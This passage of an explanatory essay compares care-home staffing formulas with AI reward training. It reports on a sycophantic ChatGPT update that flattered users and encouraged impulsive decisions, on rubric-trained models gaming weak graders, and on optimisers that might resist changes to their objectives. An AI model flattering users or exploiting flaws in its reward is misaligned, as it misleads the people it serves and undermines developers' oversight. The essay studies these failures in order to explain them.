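In November 2025, Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, introduced an exam that penalises wrong answers, with 6,000 questions on 42 topics. Like Kalai and colleagues, Artificial Analysis (2025) justified the penalty on the grounds that models and the companies that train them otherwise have an incentive to attempt every question. At launch, all but three models were more likely to answer a difficult question incorrectly than correctly.

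The exam's "hallucination rate" is the share of wrong answers among all responses that were not correct, including refusals, as *Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Nano Banana Pro boast best-in-class multimodal reasoning* explains. A model with a 59% rate gave wrong answers to 59 of every 100 questions it did not answer correctly and declined to answer the other 41.

The table combines results from Artificial Analysis (2025, 2026) and the company's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) and *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). The company updated the exam in autumn 2026, so the two columns are not directly comparable.

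| Model | Rate before the update | Rate on version 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | 88% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 92% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | 51% | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Argon (Google) | 15% | 4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (Google) | – | 11% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | – | 50% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol (OpenAI) | – | 55% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | – | 59% |

Language models don't have a fixed rate of guessing. Two companies cut their models' rates sharply within a year, and OpenAI did so between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra without losing accuracy. The rate can also go back up, as it did from GPT-6 Astra to GPT-6.2 Astra, although the newer model is more capable overall.

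The figures do not show what caused any of these changes. Google may have penalised wrong answers in training, used different examples, or changed something else. Testing whether a penalty was responsible would require comparing two versions of one model that are identical except for that penalty.

A model with a low rate can also give fewer correct answers. On the earlier version of the exam, Argon answered 50% of questions correctly and GPT-6 Astra 63%. Per 100 questions, Argon gave about 7 or 8 false answers and Astra about 19. Artificial Analysis deducted a point for each false answer and scored them almost equal, at 42 and 43. If it had counted only correct answers, Astra would have led by 13 points.

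Artificial Analysis also publishes an overall ranking of models, which now gives some weight to not guessing. Raschka, in *AA Intelligence Index*, reports that accuracy on this exam makes up 10% of the total score. Another 5% depends on how often a model avoids giving a wrong answer to the questions it doesn't answer correctly. The cautious model in the earlier example would get 6 + 5 = 11 of those 15 points, and the guesser would get 7 + 0 = 7. If Kalai and colleagues are right that companies train for leaderboards, a company that cares about this ranking now has a reason to discourage guessing.

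### The flattering update

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, one of the models in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later.

Among other changes, the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". Sycophancy means telling people what they want to hear.

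A small example shows how this can happen without anyone removing a safeguard. Suppose the main signal gives an honest reply 0.8 and a flattering one 0.5, while the new signal, users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, gives them 0.5 and 0.9. (OpenAI has not published its real scores or weights.) If the ratings make up a fifth of the reward, the honest reply wins by 0.74 to 0.58. If they make up half, the flattering reply wins by 0.70 to 0.65, even though honesty still has weight in the reward.

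The thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings also left out whether the advice was good for the user, since they recorded only whether she liked one reply. OpenAI's first account, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and too little on how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. A rater who sees only one conversation can't report what happens over the following month.

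OpenAI's checks had the same gap, since no test before release measured sycophancy. The update did well on standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it liked it, but some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI launched it anyway because the numbers were favourable, and later called this the wrong decision. Griffiths and colleagues had warned of the same tendency in hospitals.

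This is one company's explanation of its own mistake, and the update included several changes at once. It is good evidence that the process missed the flattery, but weaker evidence that thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings caused the flattery.

### Experiments that change the reward

The most direct way to test whether AI systems neglect what their reward leaves out is to add rewards one at a time and track the qualities that still have none. *RELATE* (2026) did this with a model that writes advertisements. The first version, which earned a reward only for well-structured text, wrote the best-structured advertisements, but they were repetitive and scored poorly for meaning. The second version also earned a reward for commercial performance, a measure based on clicks and conversions. Commercial performance improved significantly, but variety and meaning got worse.

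The researchers then added a reward for variety, and variety recovered. When they added one for meaning, the advertisements became more correct and relevant. These results closely match the exchange argument and Lu's findings on nursing home report cards. However, the experiment covers one narrow task. Advertisements are also short, so a phrase that attracts clicks often has to replace one that gives other information.

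Mahmoud and colleagues studied longer answers to medical and scientific questions. They trained a model with 7 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) on rubrics, using either a weak or a strong AI grader. A panel of three more capable models, not used in training, judged the same answers. The weak grader agreed with the panel on 76% to 82% of criteria, and the strong grader agreed on 92%.

At regular intervals, the researchers measured the share of criteria newly met by the model, according to its grader, that the whole panel rejected. With the weak grader, this share rose from 39% to 65% during medical training and from 63% to 75% in science. With the strong grader, it stayed between 15% and 28%, with no upward trend. A typical grading error was accepting an answer that covered only one of two required points.

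The problem so far is bad measurement. The grader misjudged things that were on the rubric, much as a careless assessor might record a shower that never took place. The researchers then looked for omissions by asking strong AI judges to compare whole answers without a rubric.

Judges with the rubric preferred the trained model, but judges without it preferred the original model, even though the training had used the strong grader. The trained model's answers were more complete but less accurate, less concise and less relevant. The rubrics mostly rewarded answers for including things, and none had a criterion with a negative weight. A model could therefore gain by adding claims, and usually lost nothing if some were false or irrelevant.

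This is the clearest evidence that better grading does not fix an incomplete rubric. But the judges without a rubric were also AI models, and may have had preferences that doctors and scientists do not share. The link between longer answers and lower quality is only a correlation.

### What more training does

A model can train too long on an imperfect reward. According to *RubricArmor* (2026), Gao and colleagues showed in 2023 that training against a reward model beyond a certain point lowers the score a better reward model gives. Yang, Guo and colleagues found the same with rubrics in *Rubric Dropout* (2026).

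A model with 8 billion parameters was trained on medical rubrics for 600 steps. Every 20 steps, it answered a separate set of 1,000 difficult health questions with grading criteria written by doctors. The weak grader used in training and a stronger grader both marked the answers. Both scores rose for about the first 240 steps. The stronger grader's score then peaked at 31.2% and fell to about 28%, while the weak grader's score kept rising to 72%.

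The loss was much larger in science, where the stronger grader's score fell from 67.5% to about 46%. Yang and colleagues point out that a grader that was merely too generous would shift every score by the same amount, so it could not make one curve fall while the other rose.

Models with 1.7 billion and 4 billion parameters showed the same pattern. The middle-sized of the three models lost the most in both subjects, so losses did not consistently rise or fall with model size. All three are far smaller than the best current systems, and these results may not apply to those systems.

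A care home that moved two hours each year from companionship to measured care would similarly have several good years before the harm appeared. However, the stronger grader in Yang's experiment still marked answers against a list, so the falling score shows that the model got worse at qualities on that list. Qualities missing from both graders' lists could have declined further or not at all.

Mahmoud and colleagues found that a better grader can postpone the decline. On a separate health exam, the model trained with the weak grader peaked at 0.293 after 200 steps, then lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. The model trained with the strong grader had reached 0.316 and was still improving when training ended.

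### What a model knows that a staffing formula doesn't

A staffing formula's only information about companionship comes from its designers or a time study. A language model, by contrast, was trained on millions of conversations in which people were kind, tactful or honest, so it starts reinforcement learning with a tendency to write like them.

Developers can preserve some of this by penalising the model for drifting away from its pretrained behaviour. For any two possible answers, the ideal result of such training is

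new odds = old odds × e^(difference in reward ÷ β),

where β is the strength of the penalty and e is about 2.718. Korbak, Perez and Buckley, whom *How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) cites, compare this to updating a belief: the pretrained model is the starting belief and the reward is the new evidence.

Suppose a man asks a model what to do after his mother's death, and the reward depends only on the practical steps in the reply. Before reinforcement learning, the model is nine times as likely to write a kind reply as a curt one. If both replies contain the same steps, they earn the same reward, so the odds stay at nine to one. When a staffing tool scores two rotas as equal, the manager picks the cheaper one, so needs the tool doesn't measure have no similar protection.

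If the curt reply has room for one more step and earns 0.1 more, the kind reply is still about three times as likely with β at 0.1. With β at 0.02, the curt reply is about 16 times as likely. The curt reply needs a reward advantage of 0.22 to overtake the kind one when β is 0.1, but only 0.04 when β is 0.02. Kindness therefore has a small weight in practice, although the reward doesn't measure it. Developers who weaken the penalty to get more reward also reduce the weight of everything the reward leaves out.

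Having people rate whole answers also helps protect unmeasured needs, because they can prefer a kind reply even if no one listed kindness as a criterion. Similarly, the judges without a rubric noticed a loss of accuracy that the rubric did not capture. But rating whole answers also let ChatGPT's users reward flattery.

### Two views of stronger optimisation

One view is that these protections are enough if developers are careful. Many good qualities do not compete with the rewarded ones, as when OpenAI reduced guessing without losing accuracy. Developers can keep the penalty for drifting, stop training early and use better graders. *Chasing the Tail* (2025) argues that a reward's accuracy in ranking the very best answers matters, rather than its overall accuracy. If so, developers can concentrate on checking how the reward ranks those answers, which is far less work than listing every human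 value.

The opposing view is that training pushes a model towards whatever the protections miss. An answer can score highly because it is good or because it exploits an error in the reward, so those errors are concentrated among the top-scoring answers. *Catastrophic Goodhart*, which the surrogate study also cites, argues that penalising drift does not help when a reward occasionally overrates an answer enormously. A rubric score cannot exceed 1, which rules out the most extreme errors, but a small error could still be enough, since the curt reply needed an advantage of only 0.04.

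Recent models provide some support for the second view. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, writes that GPT-6.2 Astra seems very good at pursuing what an AI grader would rate highly, which may not be what the user wanted. This is one commentator's impression, and outsiders cannot see the reward. Artificial Analysis found that the smaller GPT-6.2 Sol scored 2 points higher than its predecessor on the overall ranking but 14 points lower on a test of questions about software, because it left out key facts more often. Those scores don't show whether the reward was responsible.

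The experiments fit the second view better when an unrewarded quality conflicts with a rewarded one, as accuracy did once the rubrics rewarded extra claims. They provide little evidence about unrewarded qualities that the model can keep without losing reward, which may well survive a great deal of training.

A model is more vulnerable than a care home in one respect, because reinforcement learning changes its tendencies. A carer with no time to sit with a frightened resident usually still wants to, and may do so on the next quiet afternoon. But if training has removed a model's habit of kindness, the habit does not come back when the model has an opportunity to be kind.

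## How can an objective protect what it does not measure?

A manager who cannot measure companionship can still stop an optimiser from cutting all the staff time for it. One way is to set a floor, a minimum amount of time that the optimiser must leave for companionship. Other methods restrict what the optimiser changes, correct its objective along the way or let a person overrule it.

### Minimum staffing hours

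In May 2024 CMS set minimum nursing hours for American nursing homes that take part in Medicare or Medicaid, using data and research available in 2022 and 2023. Each home would have to provide 3.48 hours of nursing per resident per day, including 0.55 from registered nurses and 2.45 from nurse aides, and keep a registered nurse on site around the clock. A home with 100 residents would need 348 hours a day, including 55 from registered nurses, 245 from aides and 48 from any nursing staff.

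No home ever had to meet these minimums, as CMS's *Repeal of Minimum Staffing Standards for Long-Term Care Facilities* (2025) explains. Federal courts in Texas and Iowa struck them down in 2025, and the Texas court ruled that the government had exceeded its legal authority. In July 2025 Congress barred CMS from enforcing them until 30 September 2034. CMS then repealed them, effective 2 February 2026. The older rule, which applies again, requires a home to have a registered nurse for at least eight consecutive hours a day and otherwise "sufficient" staff.

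The main objection was that many homes could not find the staff. In one forecast that CMS cites, rural areas are 13% short of registered nurses by 2037, compared with 5% in cities. Rural and tribal homes told CMS that the rule could force them to close, even with exemptions, and a minimum does not help residents if it causes their nearest home to close.

The cost was also high. CMS estimated that the repeal would save about $5.5 billion a year over ten years and cost Medicare about $3.3 billion over that period. The savings estimate is probably too high because it mostly ignores homes that would have received exemptions. Neither figure includes the value of the time residents would have had with staff.

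CMS also objected that the rule set the same minimum hours for every home regardless of acuity, which is a weakness of any flat minimum. But a requirement based on acuity depends on what the assessment counts. According to the Medicare Rights Center, the repeal left in place a separate duty, also from the 2024 rule, to assess residents and staff the home to meet their actual needs. A home that relies on a tool that doesn't count time spent keeping residents company could believe it was meeting that duty even if staff had no time to sit with them.

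A floor on total hours protects against an operator who would cut staff. In the home with 100 staff hours, that operator would keep only the 36 hours of measured care, and welfare would fall to 6. A floor of 100 hours preserves the other 64, which staff may spend keeping residents company.

The same floor has no effect when managers move hours between kinds of care. They can still put all 100 hours into measured care, which gives a welfare of 10 with or without the floor. A floor that counts only some staff can even encourage this shift. Australia's care minutes, for example, do not count the time of an activities officer.

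### Time set aside

A home can instead reserve some hours for unmeasured care. If it reserves 40 and managers put the other 60 into measured care, welfare is

√60 + √40 = 14.07,

which is almost the maximum of 14.14. Even an operator who cuts everything else to the tool's number would have to keep 36 measured hours and 40 reserved ones, for a welfare of 12.3.

The home does not need an accurate estimate of what company is worth:

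| Hours reserved | Hours of measured care | Welfare |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 10.00 |
| 10 | 90 | 12.65 |
| 20 | 80 | 13.42 |
| 40 | 60 | 14.07 |
| 50 | 50 | 14.14 |
| 80 | 20 | 13.42 |

Reserving anywhere from 20 to 80 hours for company comes within about 5% of the best result. Most of the benefit comes from the first hours, so a rough guess captures most of it. This follows from the square roots in the example. A home whose residents cared little for company could still lose a lot by reserving 80 hours for it.

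A manager might schedule one carer from four to six every afternoon with no assigned tasks. She could sit with four residents for half an hour each. If each employee works 30 hours a week on average, this takes about half a post. Because the carer responds to whatever she finds, she can also help with needs that nobody recorded, such as those of a resident who becomes frightened at five o'clock.

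But reserved time is easy to lose. A carer sitting in the lounge looks available when a colleague needs help with a hoist, much as Brookdale's night staff seemed free to do laundry. An inspector can check that the two hours were on the rota, but it is harder to check how the carer spent them. In a badly understaffed home, reserving the time may also make somebody wait longer for the toilet. The manager will want an exception for urgent work, and if there is urgent work every afternoon, it will use up the reserved time.

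The argument for reserving time rests more on theory than on evidence, since the figures above come from an invented home. A proper test would compare homes that reserve time with similar homes that have the same total staff but reserve none.

AI training has no close equivalent, because a language model does not divide a fixed number of hours between tasks. A developer could require a minimum score for kindness before any other reward counts, but they would need a way to measure kindness.

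### More measures

The obvious repair is to add the missing need to the objective. In the example of software that recommends posts and videos, four attributes share limited space, and total utility starts at 16. Utility ends at 10 when the objective includes one attribute, 14.1 when it includes two, 17.3 when it includes three and 20 when it includes all four. An objective with three attributes leaves people better off than at the start, although the omitted attribute still falls to zero.

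Whether it is acceptable to leave an attribute unmeasured depends on the attribute. Losing all variety in videos is a nuisance, but in a care home the last unmeasured need might be supervision at night. A designer who can add only one measure should probably choose the need whose complete neglect would do the most harm, even if another is easier to score.

A new measure can also just move the boundary between what counts and what doesn't. Suppose a home with 40 residents adds a box to its daily record for "had a conversation". Talking with each resident for half an hour takes 20 hours in total, but a carer can also tick the box after a two-minute hello, and 40 of those take 80 minutes. A manager who wants every box ticked using the least staff time now has a reason to replace long visits with short ones. Recording the minutes spent with each resident instead would stop this, but carers could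 still spend those minutes looking at their phones.

Measures also have to be used with the people who need them. Australia's Integrated Assessment Tool, which the government uses to decide how much help older people receive at home, includes a scale for depression. Assessors used the scale in fewer than 3% of 22,002 trial assessments in 2023, according to a review in the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Documents related to the Integrated Assessment Tool* (2026). They complete it only when a person meets certain criteria, and the reviewers thought most people probably hadn't met them. Including the scale in the tool doesn't help a depressed person whom the criteria miss.

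Every extra question takes time from assessors and often from carers. Adding measures works best when the need is important, the measure is hard to satisfy with token effort, and the weight is high enough to affect decisions. This approach can help when a need is recorded but given no weight, but it can help with an unrecorded need only if somebody has already thought of that need.

### Leaving the rest as it was

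If designers can't list everything they care about, they might prevent the optimiser from changing anything the objective omits. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that, in their model, every gain in the proxy is an equal gain in true utility if the omitted attributes stay exactly where they started and the proxy weights the included attributes correctly.

In the home with 100 hours, this rule would fix company at 64 hours. Managers could not move any of those hours to washing, so welfare could not fall to 10. They could still make improvements that don't reduce company. If better equipment freed five hours of measured care and staff used them for more measured care, welfare would rise from 14 to 14.4.

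The rule also blocks beneficial trades, such as moving 14 hours from company to measured care, which would help residents slightly. In the recommendation example, holding diversity and well-being at their starting levels prevents the software from improving, so utility stays at 16 when it could reach 20. The rule would also preserve a bad starting point, such as a home where nobody has time for company today.

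It is harder to hold something constant without knowing what it is. Researchers have tried penalising changes to the world in general. In 2017, Armstrong and Levinstein proposed penalising an AI system according to how much the world is likely to differ from one in which the system never existed. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell expect such penalties to remain hard to apply reliably. A broad penalty also treats curing an illness as a large change, so somebody has to decide which changes to penalise.

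In a cruder version, a care home manager could require approval for any new rota that takes more than a set amount of staff time from any part of the day, whether or not the tool counts what happens then. This could protect an unrecorded need, because the manager only has to know that staff were free at four o'clock and no longer will be. Language-model developers similarly penalise a model for drifting from its earlier behaviour.

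### Revising the objective as you go

Another approach is to keep changing the objective, since one that is wrong in the long run can still be useful for a while. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's version, a person checks the state of the world at regular intervals and either switches the optimiser off or gives it a new proxy.

Without further assumptions, reviewing the proxy from time to time guarantees nothing. An optimiser could destroy a huge amount of an omitted attribute for a tiny gain in the proxy before anyone could react, and only switching it off immediately would rule that out. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore apply their Theorem 3 again at each review, still assuming that the optimiser wastes nothing it takes. Utility then keeps rising if the person always includes the most sensitive attributes (those where a little more would help most) in the proxy, and if the optimiser changes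 the world slowly compared with the time between reviews.

The care home example shows why it matters how fast managers shift hours. They begin with 36 hours of measured care and 64 hours of company, and every five years a reviewer checks which kind of care needs more time. If managers move two hours a year from company to measured care, the reviewer will tell them to start moving hours back at the second review, when measured care has reached 56 hours. Welfare is then 14.12, barely below its peak. If they move ten hours a year, measured care reaches 86 hours by the first review and welfare has dropped to 13.0, lower than when they started.

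In practice, reviews have often been slow. About a decade passed between the American time studies of the 1990s and the next national one, while an operator can cut staffing within weeks. When an update made OpenAI's model flatter users, the company began to withdraw the update after three days. But the flattery was obvious to users, and a gradual loss might have lasted much longer.

Combining revision of the proxy with the rule against changing other attributes gives the strongest result. At each step, the proxy includes the most sensitive and the least sensitive attribute, and the optimiser holds the rest constant. In the recommendation example, revenue is scarce at 1 and diversity is plentiful at 7, so the optimiser first gives up diversity to gain revenue until both are at 5, which raises total utility from 16 to 18. The optimiser then makes the same kind of trade between engagement and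 well-being, which raises total utility to 20, the best possible outcome.

This requires a designer who can add well-being to the objective when its turn comes, even though well-being is extremely hard to measure. The designer must also know which attribute is most sensitive. That is easier than scoring every attribute, because the designer can ask residents whether they would rather have another hour of company or of help with washing, but nobody will ask about a need they have never noticed. Finally, the optimiser must not resist changes to the objective, and an operator that profits from the current formula has a reason to delay them.

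Marklund and colleagues also favour revision for very capable AI agents. They suggest that an agent could keep learning what its designer wants by receiving feedback, asking questions and observing. They leave open when this would be enough to prevent a catastrophe.

### Treating the objective as uncertain

An optimiser usually takes a missing term to mean zero, but it could take it to mean that the designer never considered the matter. *Inverse Reward Design*, a 2017 paper by Hadfield-Menell and four colleagues, developed this idea for robots. The robot treats the reward its designer wrote as evidence about what the designer wants:

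P(true objective | written reward) ∝ P(written reward | true objective) × P(true objective).

The first term on the right is large when the written reward would have led to good behaviour in the environments the designer had in mind. In the paper's main example, a designer writes a reward for a robot that crosses grass and dirt. The robot later encounters lava, which was absent from the designer's test environment. Rewards that penalise lava heavily would have worked as well in that environment as rewards that ignore it, so the robot remains uncertain about lava and cautiously goes around it.

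The same reasoning applies to a staffing tool tested only in homes with one building. The formula has no term for buildings, but the tests could not have shown whether it needed one. A manager with three buildings should therefore treat the weight on buildings as unknown. Suppose cutting one of three night carers saves 1 unit, and the manager thinks there is only a 10% chance that leaving a building without a carer matters, in which case it does 20 units of harm. The expected harm is 2 units, twice the saving, so the manager should keep the carer until someone finds out whether it matters.

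Almost every new situation differs from the tests in some way, so a robot that avoids all of them will be safe but not very useful. Similarly, a manager who keeps every post that might matter will run out of money. An AI agent can ask its designer, as Marklund and colleagues suggest, but this helps only if the agent notices that there is something to ask about. The robot needs some way to tell lava from grass, and the manager needs to know how many buildings there are. Uncertainty is therefore a good remedy when the formula leaves out available information, but a much weaker one when a need leaves no trace in the data.

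### Optimising less

Designers can also limit how hard a system pursues its objective. Marklund and colleagues model this with an agent that maximises

λ × expected proxy reward − distance from the starting behaviour.

The starting behaviour is a random choice among the policies that look best to somebody who knows nothing about the environment or the designer's wishes. The larger λ is, the further the agent can move from this behaviour to increase its reward. Marklund and colleagues show that a suitably limited agent can do better than this harmless baseline if some of those policies really are better than others, a result they call "Goldilocks' law".

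The theorem shows that a good combination of λ and proxy exists, but not how to find it. The gain could also be small, because the distance penalty confines the agent to policies that already looked equally good, so it can only pick the best of them. Real training methods, such as stopping early or penalising drift, are usually less restrictive and can deliver larger gains, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that they are safe.

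The right amount of optimisation is hard to find because some needs are unmeasured, which is also why the objective is incomplete. In the care home, managers should stop after moving 14 hours to measured care, but their score keeps rising all the way to 100, much as the weak grader's score kept rising in Yang and colleagues' experiment.

Stopping training early can protect even a need that nobody has thought of, because it limits every loss, including those nobody records. It also gives up some real improvements, and a company whose competitors train for longer may not want to stop early.

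### Letting people overrule the result

A person who sees that a result is wrong can correct it without knowing how to fix the formula. An assessor who meets a frightened woman can add time for her even if no question covers fear. Australians have spent much of 2026 arguing about whether assessors should have this power.

Since November 2025, an algorithm has decided how much government-funded help older Australians get at home. An assessor fills in the Integrated Assessment Tool, and the algorithm converts the answers into one of eight funding levels. Official guidance from May 2025 had allowed assessors to accept or adjust the result (HelloCare, 2025). But the government had already decided to remove that power in the run-up to its 2024–25 budget, according to Senate inquiry evidence reported in The Medical Republic's *What are human assessors good for*.

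Under the new instructions from the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing, assessors can override the result only to recommend residential care or certain short-term programmes, such as end-of-life support. They cannot move someone between levels of ongoing home support.

The department's own advisers had not endorsed this. In 2023 the consultancy Taylor Fry reviewed the trial data that the department later used to build the algorithm. It took into account that a person might still make the final funding decision, and said its review did not cover whether the algorithm was good enough to replace that person. It also advised running such a system for a while before using it to determine funding.

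The government argues that money is limited and a standard method shares it fairly. This argument has merit, since if assessors can change the result, two people with the same needs may receive different amounts because one assessor is more generous or one family more insistent. Sam Rae, the aged care minister, also told Parliament that the algorithm relies on what assessors enter (Egan, 2026, *Aged Care Minister responds to concerns over Integrated Assessment Tool algorithm*). But an assessor's answer to a question can affect the result only if the algorithm uses that question.

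Critics in Aged Care Insite argued that the tool combines 11 clinical instruments, each with its own errors, and that no study has tested how well the combined result predicts the services people need. The Inspector-General of Aged Care's *Submission to the Support at Home program Senate inquiry* (2026) listed flaws in the tool, long waits and higher prices among the causes of faster decline in older people.

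Liao, in *Aged care assessment tool gets an escalation pathway*, reports 989 requests for review since the tool became mandatory, compared with 170 in the whole of the previous financial year. By early June 2026 the department had upheld 92 decisions and changed 132, or 59% of the two combined. Many other people withdrew their requests or had no legal right to a review. The 59% rate can't be applied to all results, because people with a strong case are more likely to request a review.

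The Senate passed a bill to restore the override by early July, though the governing Labor party voted against it. According to *Backtracking Minister promises to act on human oversight of home care algorithm* (Egan, 2026), Rae promised a new form of oversight instead. The government has since added an escalation process that lets assessors change the information that goes into the tool in complex cases, but the algorithm still sets the level.

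That is a poor substitute for an override. It can correct a mistaken answer, but if the tool has no question about the person's need, there is no answer to correct. An assessor who is sure that the level is too low could raise it only by exaggerating some other need. The person might then get the right amount of help, but the records would be false and would mislead anyone who later used them to improve the algorithm.

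In October 2026 the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about the federal government, found that the department had run the system unreasonably. The investigation did not test how often the algorithm was wrong. EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026) reports that the Ombudsman recommended a law allowing officials to replace a result that is clinically inappropriate or against the person's interests. The department "noted" the recommendation and expects to open a review route for exceptional circumstances in January 2027. An independent review of the algorithm is due in the first half of that year. Yesil's *Australia Senate Demands Aged Care Algorithm Overhaul* (2026) reports that in November a Senate committee called for immediate legislation.

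To override a result in practice, assessors need both the legal power to do so and a way to see how their answers led to it, which is difficult with what the Ombudsman called a "technological black box". The department published information about the algorithm in October, but the Ombudsman could not yet say whether outside experts could use that information to reproduce results. The Australian Human Rights Commission's *Commissioners welcome Ombudsman probe of automated aged care assessments* (2026) also treats transparency, a right to review and human oversight as essential.

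People must also be able to use the power without being penalized for it. Former Brookdale managers said they could schedule extra staff but risked losing part of their bonus if they did so repeatedly. The extra care also needs funding. If the total budget is fixed, each increase for one person leaves less for others, including people whose assessors followed the algorithm. OpenAI's expert testers lacked a different power. They could raise doubts about the flattering update before its release but could not stop it.

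Overrides can also reduce care, as when the Brookdale director overruled a tool by limiting homes to two extra employees. A rule could let assessors raise a result on their own judgement but require a second opinion to lower it. This would protect people whose needs the tool missed, but it would increase spending because results that were too high would be harder to correct.

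## Which audits find a need nobody recorded?

An audit that uses only a system's own data will miss any need the system didn't record, however careful the auditor is. If the assessment of the woman with dementia has no line for companionship, an auditor who compares it with the tool's total and the rota will find nothing wrong.

An auditor needs information from outside the system to find an unrecorded need, but can find unweighted and overridden needs from the system's own data. To find an unweighted need, the auditor can change one answer on an assessment and run the calculation again. If a resident's answer about loneliness changes from "never" to "always" and the result stays the same, loneliness has no weight for that resident. The auditor should repeat the test for different kinds of resident, since North Dakota's classification counts depression for only some of them. To find an overridden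 need, the auditor compares the computed hours with the hours staff worked. Neither test can find an unrecorded need, because such a need has no answer to change and no computed hours to compare.

### Comparing scores with people's health

One outside source an audit can use is what happens to people. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) used it to audit a commercial algorithm that American health systems used to choose patients for extra help with complex illnesses.

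The algorithm used insurance claims, but not race, to give each patient a risk score. At the hospital in the study, patients in the top 3% of scores automatically qualified for the programme. The score predicted how much each patient's care would cost in the following year. Cost is a tempting proxy for need because sick people usually cost more to treat and insurers already record what they spend.

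The researchers compared 6,079 Black patients with 43,539 White patients. Black and White patients with the same score went on to cost about the same, so if the researchers had checked only the algorithm's cost forecasts, they would have found little wrong. They therefore counted each patient's chronic illnesses and looked at test results such as blood pressure and blood sugar. At the score where patients automatically qualified, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses and White patients had 3.8.

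Black patients cost about $1,800 a year less than White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. The researchers attributed the difference to unequal access to care. Someone who can't get to a doctor costs an insurer little while the illness gets worse, and the algorithm treated that low cost as a sign of low need.

To estimate how many patients had missed out, Obermeyer and colleagues simulated replacing healthier White patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. In the simulation, the share of Black patients among those who qualified rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

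To repair the algorithm, the researchers trained new versions on the same kind of data to predict different outcomes. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group when the target was total cost and 26.7% when it was the number of chronic illnesses. This increase was smaller than in the simulation, which used patients' actual illnesses rather than a forecast. The manufacturer then found the same bias in its own data on 3.7 million patients. Working with the researchers, it tried a score that combined predicted health with predicted cost. This reduced the gap between Black patients' excess illness and that of White patients with the same score by 84%.

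The hospital had already recorded these illnesses, so they are closer to an unweighted need than an unrecorded one. The audit would have worked less well for undiagnosed illnesses, which are probably more common among people with poor access to care.

An auditor could test a staffing tool in the same way, by comparing residents to whom it assigns equal minutes of care on an outcome that it does not use. If residents in homes with several buildings have more injuries at night than residents with the same minutes in single-building homes, the tool is probably missing something about buildings, even if nobody has worked out what. But this works only if the auditor thinks to compare those two groups and the need affects an outcome that somebody measures. An audit of hospital admissions could miss a woman who is frightened every afternoon, because she may never go to hospital because of her fear.

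### Asking nurses whether the staffing was right

Nurses on the shift know about many needs that are never recorded. RAFAELA, a staffing system that almost every Finnish hospital uses, includes this knowledge in its calculation. Fagerström and Vainikainen (2014) describe the method in *Nurses' Experiences of Nonpatient Factors That Affect Nursing Workload*.

Every day, nurses score each patient from 1 to 4 in six areas, one of which combines teaching with emotional support, for a total of 6 to 24 points. The ward's workload is its patients' combined points divided by the number of nurses who looked after them that day. For four to six weeks, every nurse also rates each shift from −3 to +3, where 0 means that staffing matched the patients' needs. The hospital fits a straight line to the daily ratings and workloads, and the workload at which the line gives a rating of 0 becomes the ward's optimal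 level.

This can allow for a need that the scores omit. Suppose that on one ward the line is

average rating = 0.25 × (points per nurse − 24),

with positive ratings for shifts that were too busy. The optimal workload is 24 points, so 240 points require ten nurses. On a second ward, patients need a lot of reassurance that the scores don't fully reflect. Nurses there feel overstretched sooner, and the line crosses zero at 20 points. The same 240 points now require 12 nurses. The calculation has added two nurses for the reassurance without anybody naming it.

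Some evidence suggests that the ratings reflect patients' safety as well as nurses' comfort. PSQH's *Study Finds Overworked Nurses Can Lead to 40% Increase in Patient Death* reports on a year of data from 36 units in four Finnish hospitals. When the workload was above the optimal level, the risk of a patient dying was 43% higher. But patients also did better when the workload was below that level, so nurses may give a 0 to shifts on which some needs still go unmet, such as the loneliness of a patient who never rings the bell and so adds nothing to anyone's workload.

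Other researchers use shorter questions. *Patient Outcomes and Nurse Understaffing in For-Profit Hospitals* averages nurses' answers about whether their workload is safe, because hours per patient can miss things like sudden changes in patients' needs. When Griffiths and colleagues tested the Safer Nursing Care Tool, they also asked whether staff had missed their breaks, since working through breaks can hide a shortage. In several units of one hospital, though, nurses entered "yes" and "no" the wrong way round, apparently because of faulty training, and the researchers had to correct the data.

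In the same study, staffing at a specialist hospital with many small units averaged 50% more than the tool required. Managers there might have been wasteful, or they might have been staffing for needs that the tool did not count. An auditor looking for omissions could start by asking experienced managers why they regularly staff their wards above the tool's number.

British guidance also combines a tool with professional judgement, but gives that judgement a weaker role than RAFAELA does. English guidance treats it mainly as a way of interpreting the tool's figures, and warns that judgement on its own is subjective. Welsh guidance gives it equal weight in principle, but Allen and colleagues found that the official template left relatively little room to record it. All six organisations in their study trained nurses thoroughly in using the tool, and three had outsiders check its data, but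 only one had formal guidance on how to explain a professional judgement.

This matters when a nurse has to defend the judgement to the people who control the budget. One lead nurse described asking for two more nurses and being asked, "what will they actually be doing?" The nurse could say that patients would have a better experience, but couldn't put a number on it. Finland's method avoids some of this difficulty because it turns the judgement into a number before the budget meeting.

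### Comparing payroll with assessed needs

Payroll records are independent of the assessment, and homes have reason to keep them accurate because staff expect to be paid. American nursing homes use these records to report daily staffing hours to CMS. An auditor can compare those hours with the hours that residents' acuity implies.

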